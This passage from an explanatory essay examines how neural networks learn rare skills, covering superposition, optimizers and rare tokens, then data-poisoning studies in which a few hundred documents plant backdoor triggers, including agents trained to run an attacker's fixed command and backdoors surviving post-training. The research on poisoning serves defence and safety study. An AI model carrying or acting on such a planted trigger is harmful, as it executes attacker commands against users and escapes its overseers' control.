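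Evidence from language models partly supports this. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout pretraining. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 composite ones, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". Tasks passed a fixed accuracy threshold in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks mostly came after their components. Composites are probably also rarer in text, so this order alone doesn't show that composition matters. Better evidence of shared structure is that the researchers could predict how a model would learn a composite task from its progress on tasks with similar internal representations. But learning the components doesn't guarantee learning the composite, and accuracy on composites that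 involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training.

The mix of training data can also determine whether a network reuses common parts. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each "child" problem combined the answer to a "parent" problem with a new parity. When children came up 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first, so it could build on them. When children came up five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently by direct shortcuts. If chat models behave similarly, a developer who adds many examples of one emergency, and few of the general skills it calls for, could end up with a patch instead of a response built on those skills. However, this extrapolates a long way from small logic problems.

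### When features have to share space

In the parity experiment, each skill counts as either learned or unlearned. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found an intermediate outcome. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can still give each of five features its own direction if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because the presence of one feature distorts the network's reading of any others that overlap with it.

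Their network receives a list of feature values $x$, compresses it into a shorter list $Wx$, and tries to reconstruct the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which filters out some of the interference. Each feature is absent, with value 0, with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. $S$ is called the sparsity. The loss is

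$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ is a number that the researchers choose for each feature. A mistake about a feature with an importance of 10 raises the loss ten times as much as the same mistake about a feature with an importance of 1.

A network with two dimensions and five features to learn stored more of the features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important feature. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

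The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, is easy to calculate. Let a common feature be present with probability $q_1$ and a rare one with probability $q_2$. There are three natural arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Store only the common feature | $I_2\,(q_2/3 - q_2^2/4)$ |
| Store only the rare feature | $I_1\,(q_1/3 - q_1^2/4)$ |
| Store both, in opposite directions | $q_1 q_2\,(I_1 + I_2)/6$ |

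The last arrangement causes errors only when both features are present, because they then partly cancel out.

Suppose that the common feature is present in 10% of inputs and has an importance of 1, while the rare one is present in one input in a million. If the importance of the rare feature is below about 0.05, the best of the three arrangements is to drop it. From there up to about 1.85 million, the best is to overlap the two. Only above that does the rare feature get the dimension to itself. In this example, then, rarity doesn't cause the network to drop a feature, but it makes a dedicated dimension almost unattainable. The reason is that the benefit of storing the rare feature and the cost of the overlap both arise only when the rare feature is present. (This assumes that training finds the best arrangement, which could take very long for such a rare feature.)

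Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the version of this problem in which both features are equally sparse. They varied the features' relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

Rarity matters more when several features must share limited space. In another experiment, five equally important features shared two dimensions, and four of them were each present in 5% of inputs. As Elhage and colleagues made the fifth rarer, the others moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, with the fifth feature dropped. False alarms help explain this change. Neighboring directions in a pentagon partly agree, so a common feature can make the network register a rare neighbor that isn't there. The loss from these errors depends on how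 often the common feature is present, so it stays about the same as the rare feature becomes rarer and the benefit of storing it shrinks.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When features were often present, each neuron served a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to serve several at once, starting with the least important features, until every neuron was shared. A rare behavior could therefore have its own direction while sharing all its neurons with other behaviors, so removing those neurons would damage the other behaviors too.

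Overlap also makes features harder to find. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues consider two very sparse features that share one dimension. A readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, but the best linear readout recovers only half. A researcher who looks for a rare feature with a linear method could therefore underestimate how well the network represents it.

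### Importance and stakes

In these experiments, the researchers set the importance of each feature by hand. In a language model, a feature's importance depends on how much it improves the prediction of the next token. A feature that marks a person as being in danger may change only a few words of a typical text, so its importance to training would be small, however serious the danger.

Developers can increase the loss on dangerous examples, but they have to identify those examples first. In the two-feature calculation, they would also have to multiply the importance of a one-in-a-million feature by almost two million to give it a dimension of its own. They can also make the feature more common in training, as they do with harmful requests when they teach a model to refuse. If it were present in 5% of inputs, multiplying its importance by about 36 would be enough.

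A feature without its own dimension may work well most of the time but fail when it appears in an unusual combination. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. This lets two features share a dimension without canceling out during training. If they do occur together later, each makes the other harder for the network to detect. Suppose that a chat model stored signs of a medical emergency opposite to signs of a cheerful mood because the two seldom coincide in text. A message like the sleepless driver's contains both, so the model could miss the emergency even though it recognizes ordinary emergencies well.

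### Overlap and adversarial examples

An attacker can produce such combinations deliberately with an adversarial example, an input with small changes designed to mislead a network. Elhage and colleagues measured how much damage changes of up to 10% of the average size of an input could do. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension.

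When features overlap, an attacker can change the network's reading of one feature by making tiny changes to every feature that overlaps with it, as well as by changing the feature itself. If the target overlaps by 0.2 with each of 100 others, the best attack of a given total size moves the reading $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.2^2} \approx 2.2$ times as far as it could without overlap, before any filtering by the ReLU. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this weakness, because overlap is the best solution for the average input.

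Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether the correlation between overlap and vulnerability is causal, in both directions, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied sparsity to change the amount of superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. To test the other direction, they trained networks on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs, which made the networks more robust and also reduced superposition at the same sparsity.

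Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests that those classifiers' features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis explain their results by the difference between average and worst-case training, which is also central to the necessity theorems. Ordinary training keeps interference low on the average input, while adversarial training keeps it low on the worst inputs it can find.

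*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found a more complicated pattern by comparing the estimated number of features a network effectively uses with its number of neurons. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was complex or the network small. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, it increased the number of features and still improved robustness. The two papers may be compatible, because more features need not mean more overlap if there are enough neurons for all of them. But these results count against treating superposition as a general explanation of adversarial examples. The case for a causal link is strongest in toy networks and in networks that are short of capacity.

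### How far the results carry over

Large language models don't learn skills as neatly as the parity networks do. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in a family of models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a particular size, as the theory predicts, but on most it improved at several sizes, perhaps because several skills contribute to each prediction. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. If that is wrong, a large model may have partly learned to handle a rare danger, succeeding on some versions and failing on others.

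The fixed capacity limit is also a simplification. Larger networks have more capacity, but they learn more from the same data, an effect the scaling-law derivation leaves out. Large models clearly store many rare facts. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can recall facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. So the 20,000th skill in the worked example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict which skills a real model lacks.

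Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks. They think its link to adversarial examples may also carry over, but hesitate to speculate about how much superposition explains those examples in practice. They consider the exact geometry much more uncertain, so the factor of 2.5 at which the network drops a rare feature shouldn't be applied to a chat model. The features in their main experiments are also independent of each other, whereas signs of real danger also appear in many ordinary situations.

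Testing these predictions on a large model requires knowing how often the model needs each skill. Nobody can measure this for most skills, but researchers can count how often each word occurs in the training text.

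## Rare words in language models

In English text, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/k$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of the text, and the rarest would appear about once every 570,000 tokens. But the 49,000 tokens outside the top thousand would make up about a third of the text. Real counts are similar. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of English Wikipedia and the top thousand for 55% to 66%, depending on how the model splits text into tokens.

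*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) defines heavy-tailed class imbalance as the case where rare classes together make up a large share of the data. In language modeling, each possible next token is a class. A network can fail on a single class with 1% of the data and still have a good average loss, but not if it fails on every rare word. Training on expected loss therefore pushes a network to learn rare words as a group, although each one contributes very little to the loss.

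### Gradient descent and Adam

How well a network responds to that pressure depends on its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while the Adam optimizer made progress on every group.

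Rare words might be hard to predict for reasons other than their rarity, so the researchers created a similar imbalance in images. They started with a set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images of each digit, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made the new images by copying existing ones and putting a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent and Adam both learned the original set easily. On the enlarged set, Adam made progress on both halves, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. The gap also appeared when every update used the whole dataset, so it isn't caused by small random samples missing the rare classes.

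The effect appears even in a linear classifier, which has a single layer of weights. Kunstner and colleagues trained one on random inputs unrelated to the classes, with class frequencies proportional to $1/k$. The classifier could fit the data only by memorizing every example, which was possible because the inputs had so many dimensions. Gradient descent again made less progress on the rare classes than Adam did.

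Class imbalance slows learning only when examples overlap, as they do in ordinary text. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that each points in a direction unrelated to all the others, the classifier learns each one independently. Examples from common classes then have no advantage over those from rare classes, and gradient descent fits every class quickly.

A deliberately crude model shows what Adam changes. Suppose each class $k$ has a weight $w_k$ of its own, which training should bring to zero, and the average loss is $\sum_k \pi_k w_k^2/2$, where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the class. A step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ is

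$$w_k \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\pi_k)\,w_k$$

The step size $\alpha$ can't go much above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common class, or training becomes unstable on that class. At $\alpha = 1/\pi_1$, with frequencies proportional to $1/k$, each step removes a fraction $1/k$ of the remaining error on the $k$th most common class. One step therefore removes all the error on the most common class, while halving the error takes about 690 steps for the 1,000th class and 6,900 for the 10,000th.

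Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. In the simplest version, called sign descent, only the sign of the gradient is left:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \alpha\,\frac{\pi_k w_k}{|\pi_k w_k|} = w_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)$$

The frequency cancels out, so a weight used only for a rare word changes as fast as any other. In effect, every class has the same influence on how fast the network learns, although the loss still counts each class by its frequency.

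For a simple classifier, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ after time $t$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, where $\pi_k$ is the fraction of the data in that class. Gradient descent therefore needs a thousand times as long to reach the same loss on a word a thousand times rarer. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at the same rate for every class. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favors sign descent because each class has its own weights.

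*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a model that predicts each word from the one before it. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. The number for sign descent grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, so sign descent is about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. Tests on real web text matched these predictions. However, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when rare words make up a small enough share of the text.

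Token frequency still affects learning with Adam. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Adam to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short period and flattened out again. The drop tended to come later for less frequent tokens.

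### Muon and facts that share weights

One weakness of Adam is that it rescales each weight separately, while a real network spreads what it knows about a word over many weights. A newer optimizer, Muon, treats a whole matrix of weights at once. To explain why this helps with rare facts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, describe parts of a language model as an associative memory. This is a matrix that turns a key, such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in", into a value, such as "New York City". If the vectors $e_{s_i}$ and $e_{o_i}$ represent the key and value of fact $i$, the matrix is

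$$W = \sum_i e_{o_i} e_{s_i}^{\top}$$

Each fact contributes one term that can affect every entry in the matrix, so a single entry may help store thousands of facts. As with the competing skills in small networks, the more common fact usually determines which way a shared entry moves, and Adam's rescaling then speeds up a change that can harm the rare fact. Muon splits the gradient matrix into independent components and gives them all the same strength. When the keys and values are orthogonal, these components roughly correspond to facts and their original strengths reflect how often the facts occur, so equalizing them removes most of the effect of frequency.

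Wang and colleagues first tested which parts of a model benefit from Muon, using a language model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps, the loss on new text was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. They then used Muon only for the matrices that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and Adam for those that determine which earlier words the model attends to. This gave a loss of 3.59, which preserved 94% of the improvement. The reverse arrangement gave 3.89.

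These losses are averages over all words, so the researchers ran a second experiment to test rare facts directly. They trained a model on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and tested it on details such as birthdays and employers. All the optimizers, including gradient descent, reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rare ones, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam, with less variation between runs.

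Wang and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized memory, a single Muon training step large enough to bring the best-learned fact to a probability of 99% makes the worst-learned fact almost as probable. With sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, the result of such a step depends on how the facts are laid out. Learning is balanced if the facts use separate entries, but with some overlapping layouts the probability of the worst-learned fact shrinks toward zero as the number of facts grows.

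*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to all of training and finds that Muon learns common and rare facts at nearly the same speed. It also shows that sign descent could match Muon if it worked in coordinates where each fact had its own entry, but nobody knows those coordinates in a real network.

Muon's advantage may not last through later training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. With enough pretraining data, the models pretrained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning, and larger models reached that point with less data per parameter. The comparison measured overall performance, not performance on rare words specifically, but it matters for chat models because they all go through further training.

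These results weaken claim 2 of the pessimistic argument, that networks learn skills roughly in order of their weight in the loss. Part of that order comes from the optimizer, so a developer can change it without adding rare examples. But a faster optimizer doesn't increase the network's capacity, so a network too small to learn every skill will still learn the common ones over the rare ones.

### What the network builds

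Jing Liu and co-authors looked for structure specific to rare words in GPT-2 models and in Pythia, a family of open language models. They describe the results in *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025). All three papers examine the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, just before the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss on each token changed, in either direction:

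$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{neuron } i \text{ fixed}}\right|$$

They then ranked the neurons by this influence. For common words, influence declined smoothly with rank, following a power law. For rare words, a small group at the top had more influence than the power law predicted. This group made up about 1% of the layer in *Distributed Specialization*, but only the top 15 to 20 neurons in *No Clustering, No Routing* (out of 6,400 for GPT-2 XL). The group was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

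Liu found that these neurons neither activate in tight clusters nor get their input from particular attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Both would be expected if the neurons formed a module. On a standard measure of clustering, two groups of rare-word neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.11 and 0.07, against 0.09 for randomly chosen neurons. Silencing the most influential attention head lowered the activation of the rare-word neurons by 8.2%, hardly more than the 7.4% for a random head. Silencing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 45.3%. These neurons therefore seem to get their input from many heads at once.

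The papers differ on how closely the neurons work together. *Emergent Specialization* describes a "coordinated subnetwork" and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the neurons' activations, against 0.03 for random neurons. But its appendix gives correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052, and in two of the five models these were about the same as for random neurons. The two measures can differ because correlation measures whether activations rise and fall together, while cosine similarity is also high between neurons that are both usually active.

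*Distributed Specialization* offers only modest evidence that rare-word neurons coordinate. The activity of 100 rare-word neurons would vary along about 72 to 81 independent directions, compared with 82 to 90 for random neurons. The rare-word neurons also scored higher on clustering in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The null result in *No Clustering, No Routing* makes tight coordination even less likely.

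The papers also don't establish that these neurons are a dedicated mechanism in the full sense. That would require silencing the whole group and checking that predictions get worse for rare words but not for common ones. Liu describes the findings as correlational. The neurons also appear to handle rare words in general, and rare words are common as a group. A neuron that raised or lowered the probability of all rare words could influence them greatly without storing anything about any particular word. *Distributed Specialization* also excludes the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, although they are the closest counterpart to an emergency that occurs once in a million messages.

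Individual rare words seem to get fewer features of their own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that correspond to a single token. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency make up about 18% of the vocabulary but have 66.5% of these features. Rarer tokens make up about 80% of the vocabulary but have only 27.8%. Most rare words must therefore share features with others, which is consistent with toy models of superposition.

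For some tasks, a model can handle rare words with the same mechanism it uses for common ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a list of unrelated words, then repeated the beginning of the list, so that the model had to copy the word that came next. They divided the words into four frequency bands and searched for the connections between components that the model needed for each band. They found different connections for rare and common words, but connections found for only one band helped almost as much with the others, providing 81% to 97% of the improvement they provided in their own band. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different results, so the differences between bands are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

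The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of words correctly in every frequency band. The smallest copied only 30% correctly in the rarest band and 67% in the most common, so the general copying mechanism handles rare words well only if the model is large enough. The study didn't test for specialized features inside components, so its results are compatible with the rare-word neurons. Together, these studies suggest that a network can develop specialized mechanisms for rare cases without putting them in a separate module, and that it also reuses general mechanisms where the task allows.

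### Why words are an easy case

Every occurrence of a rare word comes with an exact training label. When the next word in a text is "thulium", a model that gave it a low probability gets a large loss and a gradient toward the right output. Over trillions of tokens of pretraining, even a very rare word can supply millions of these gradients. Adam and Muon can use these gradients well because they point in the right direction.

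A dangerous situation seldom has such an exact label. In ordinary text, the reply to a message like the sleepless driver's might be a joke or encouragement instead of a warning. If most replies in the training data are cheerful, an optimizer that learns rare cases faster will learn the wrong reply sooner. Developers can supply the label by writing the right answer themselves, but they can't write millions of them. Planted triggers, which also come with an exact label, show that a model can learn a rare behavior from few examples.

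## Planted triggers that a few hundred documents suffice to teach

In a poisoning experiment, researchers add a small number of documents to a model's training data to teach it a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They do this mainly because an attacker might do the same to a commercial model by publishing text on the web. The experiments are also the strongest counterexample to the idea that networks don't learn rare behaviors, because the researchers know exactly how many examples each model saw.

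### Number and share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anthropic, which took part in the study, shows in a post that the behavior appeared abruptly once a model had seen roughly 100 to 250 of the documents, regardless of how much clean text it had seen.

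For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens, or 1.6 in a million, so the planted behavior was about as rare as the one-in-a-million danger in the earlier comparison with commas. If learning it reduced the loss on each poisoned token by 5 units, it lowered the expected loss by only 0.000008, less than a tenth of the reduction from learning the commas. The model still learned the behavior, which fits the version of Michaud and colleagues' theory in which a skill requires a minimum number of examples, whatever their share of the data.

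Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a model that uses software tools. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and above that threshold the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The threshold therefore depends on the behavior and the kind of training.

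### What survives post-training

When Souly and colleagues trained one model further on clean text alone, its backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behavior survives post-training in agents that run commands on a user's computer. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave them three stages of clean post-training. The planted behavior was to issue one fixed command from the attacker whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string that never occurs in normal text, and the other was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts included the command, averaged over three training runs.

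| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
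| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely changed the rates, and larger models retained the behavior better. The rates look high because they allow 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. Results also varied widely between runs, with the middle-sized model's final rate for the ordinary trigger ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

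These figures come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Documents that demonstrated the link in sample conversations were much less effective, with a final rate of 3.2% for the largest model and the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the statements give a model a belief it can apply in new formats, and that clean post-training easily overwrites an imitated pattern.

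After post-training, the models almost never gave false alarms. They never issued the command on a standard set of shell tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on other prompts without the trigger. If one message in ten thousand were a true case, as in the earlier screening example, that rate would produce at most about six false alarms for each true case, instead of a hundred.

However, 0.1% of this training data is about 500,000 documents. In five runs with 250 documents, the agents never issued the command after post-training. With 2,500, the final rate was at most 1.4%, even with 32 attempts. With 50,000, it was 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model and 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller amount of clean data. Because these were single runs, it remains unclear whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters more for this kind of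 behavior. The figure of 250 documents therefore holds for a simple behavior measured directly after pretraining. Anthropic also cautions that it may not hold for more complex behaviors, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

### Clean data can sharpen a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists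 had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the task of writing numbers, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The fitted model mostly attributes German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the behavior when the trigger is present is

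$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 50 poisoned examples it stays at 0.03 despite the clean data, so contrast can't replace a minimum number of examples.

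The experiments match the model on several points. Removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German replies to zero. But the model doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

Developers already use this kind of contrast when they train chat models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model learns to rely on whatever separates the two groups. For example, if every emergency in the data contained the words "I want to die" and no harmless message did, adding harmless messages could strengthen a patch tied to those words.

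### Why so few examples are enough

A planted trigger is a fixed and distinctive cue. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted several kinds of text into one pretraining run and found that the model memorized sequences of rare tokens most easily. The response to the trigger is also consistent, so every poisoned document pushes the weights in much the same direction.

Most importantly, nothing else in the data competes for the cue. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and response by one unit, and each clean document weakens it by $\varepsilon$. The final strength is then

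$$n_p - \varepsilon n_c$$

If clean documents never contain the trigger, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and only the number of poisoned documents matters. At 1,000 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens are 260 million documents. If each undid a millionth of what a poisoned document taught, they would cancel 260 poisoned documents, more than the 250 that were enough. Real training isn't this linear, but the calculation shows how little the clean text can have interfered.

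Theory for simpler systems agrees. Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyze a classifier trained with squared loss. For a trigger of fixed strength, they prove that the classifier learns the planted association more strongly as the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + \tau s^2}$$

increases. Here $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data along the trigger's direction, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are positive constants. The association is therefore strongest where clean data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that if clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily weak trigger along it can succeed. A sufficiently flexible model then performs well on both clean and triggered inputs, so the planted behavior costs almost nothing in ordinary accuracy.

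The network also doesn't have to learn the response from scratch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. The models recognized the trigger in their early layers. Of the ten attention heads most important to the trigger's effect, three to six were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text. The trigger thus has its own recognizer but acts through heads that the model also uses for ordinary text. Toy networks also quickly learned rare skills that, like this one, were built largely from common parts. The paper leaves open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

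Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to examine models from the same family. Many features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet silencing them rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Other features controlled the switch, and silencing a group of them lowered its rate by up to 79 percentage points. Recognizing the cue and acting on it are partly separate, so a researcher who finds a feature that detects danger can't assume that it produces the safe response.

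Planted mechanisms are often, but not always, specific to their trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the behavior. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports backdoored models in which words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers.

### From triggers to dangerous situations

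The variety of dangerous situations is a bigger obstacle to safety training than the number of examples. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning included 110,295 safety prompts. Models learned to produce gibberish from 250 documents, and at that rate the prompts would be enough for about 440 separate triggers, or about 150 at the minimum of 750 examples that Pallakonda and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because these thresholds come from different kinds of training, but dangerous situations take far more than a few hundred forms.

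Dangerous situations lack the fixed cue that a trigger has. The sleepless driver's message shares hardly any words with a report of a gas leak or a suicide note. *AdvBDGen* (2024) found that triggers defined by a style of writing, which vary in wording, became less effective when poisoned examples were scarce. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a hypothesis that could explain this. A trigger made of fixed words may require changes only to the weights for those words, while one based on meaning may require broader changes.

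Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger, a family of strings, is an intermediate case. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model responded to unseen members about as often as to familiar ones (92.0% and 92.2%). The model did generalize, but all the strings shared a distinctive word.

The right response to danger varies too. The driver needs to be told to stop and rest, and someone who smells gas needs to be told to leave the building. A model that learned to give both the same hotline number would be consistent but not useful. Hu and colleagues planted a single fixed command, and they leave open whether a behavior that adapts to circumstances would be as durable.

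Safety behaviors differ from planted triggers most in how much other training data competes with them. Ordinary training data almost never contain a planted trigger, but they contain many cheerful messages with cheerful replies, and post-training rewards helpfulness on most prompts. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning had about 2.04 million prompts outside the safety datasets. In the simple sum above, if each of them undid 5% of what a safety prompt taught, they would cancel more than 90% of the safety training. The share of safety examples would then matter as well as their number. This competition also makes the persistence of backdoors weaker evidence that safety behaviors will persist. Clean post-training may fail to remove a backdoor because the data never contain its trigger, whereas further training in helpfulness can act directly on the habits that a safety behavior has to override.

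The poisoning experiments therefore refute the claim that rarity by itself prevents a network from learning a dedicated mechanism. A narrow mechanism is easy to learn when its cue is distinctive and its response is simple. The experiments don't show that a broad one is easy to learn, and they give developers reason to worry that a few hundred similar safety examples will produce only a narrow mechanism.

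A defender of the analogy could reply that a situation may take many outward forms and still produce the same cue inside the network. If pretraining has already produced a feature for danger, safety training only has to connect that feature to a cautious response, much as a planted trigger uses the network's existing ability to choose a language. A few examples might then teach a broad behavior, because the feature would already respond to many kinds of danger. This would help the sleepless driver only if the cheerful message activated the feature.

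## Refusing harmful requests: where the decision is made

Refusals are a good test of whether safety training can build on an existing feature for danger, because developers train them heavily and researchers have traced how they work in many models. A network must first recognize that a request is harmful and then refuse it, and the binding is the learned link between these two steps. A model could recognize harm with general structure but refuse through a patch, so each step needs separate evidence.

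### Recognizing harm

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses the combination, because mixing the two produces toxic chloramine gas. Neither product suggests harm by itself, so a mechanism that reacted only to alarming words would miss the danger.

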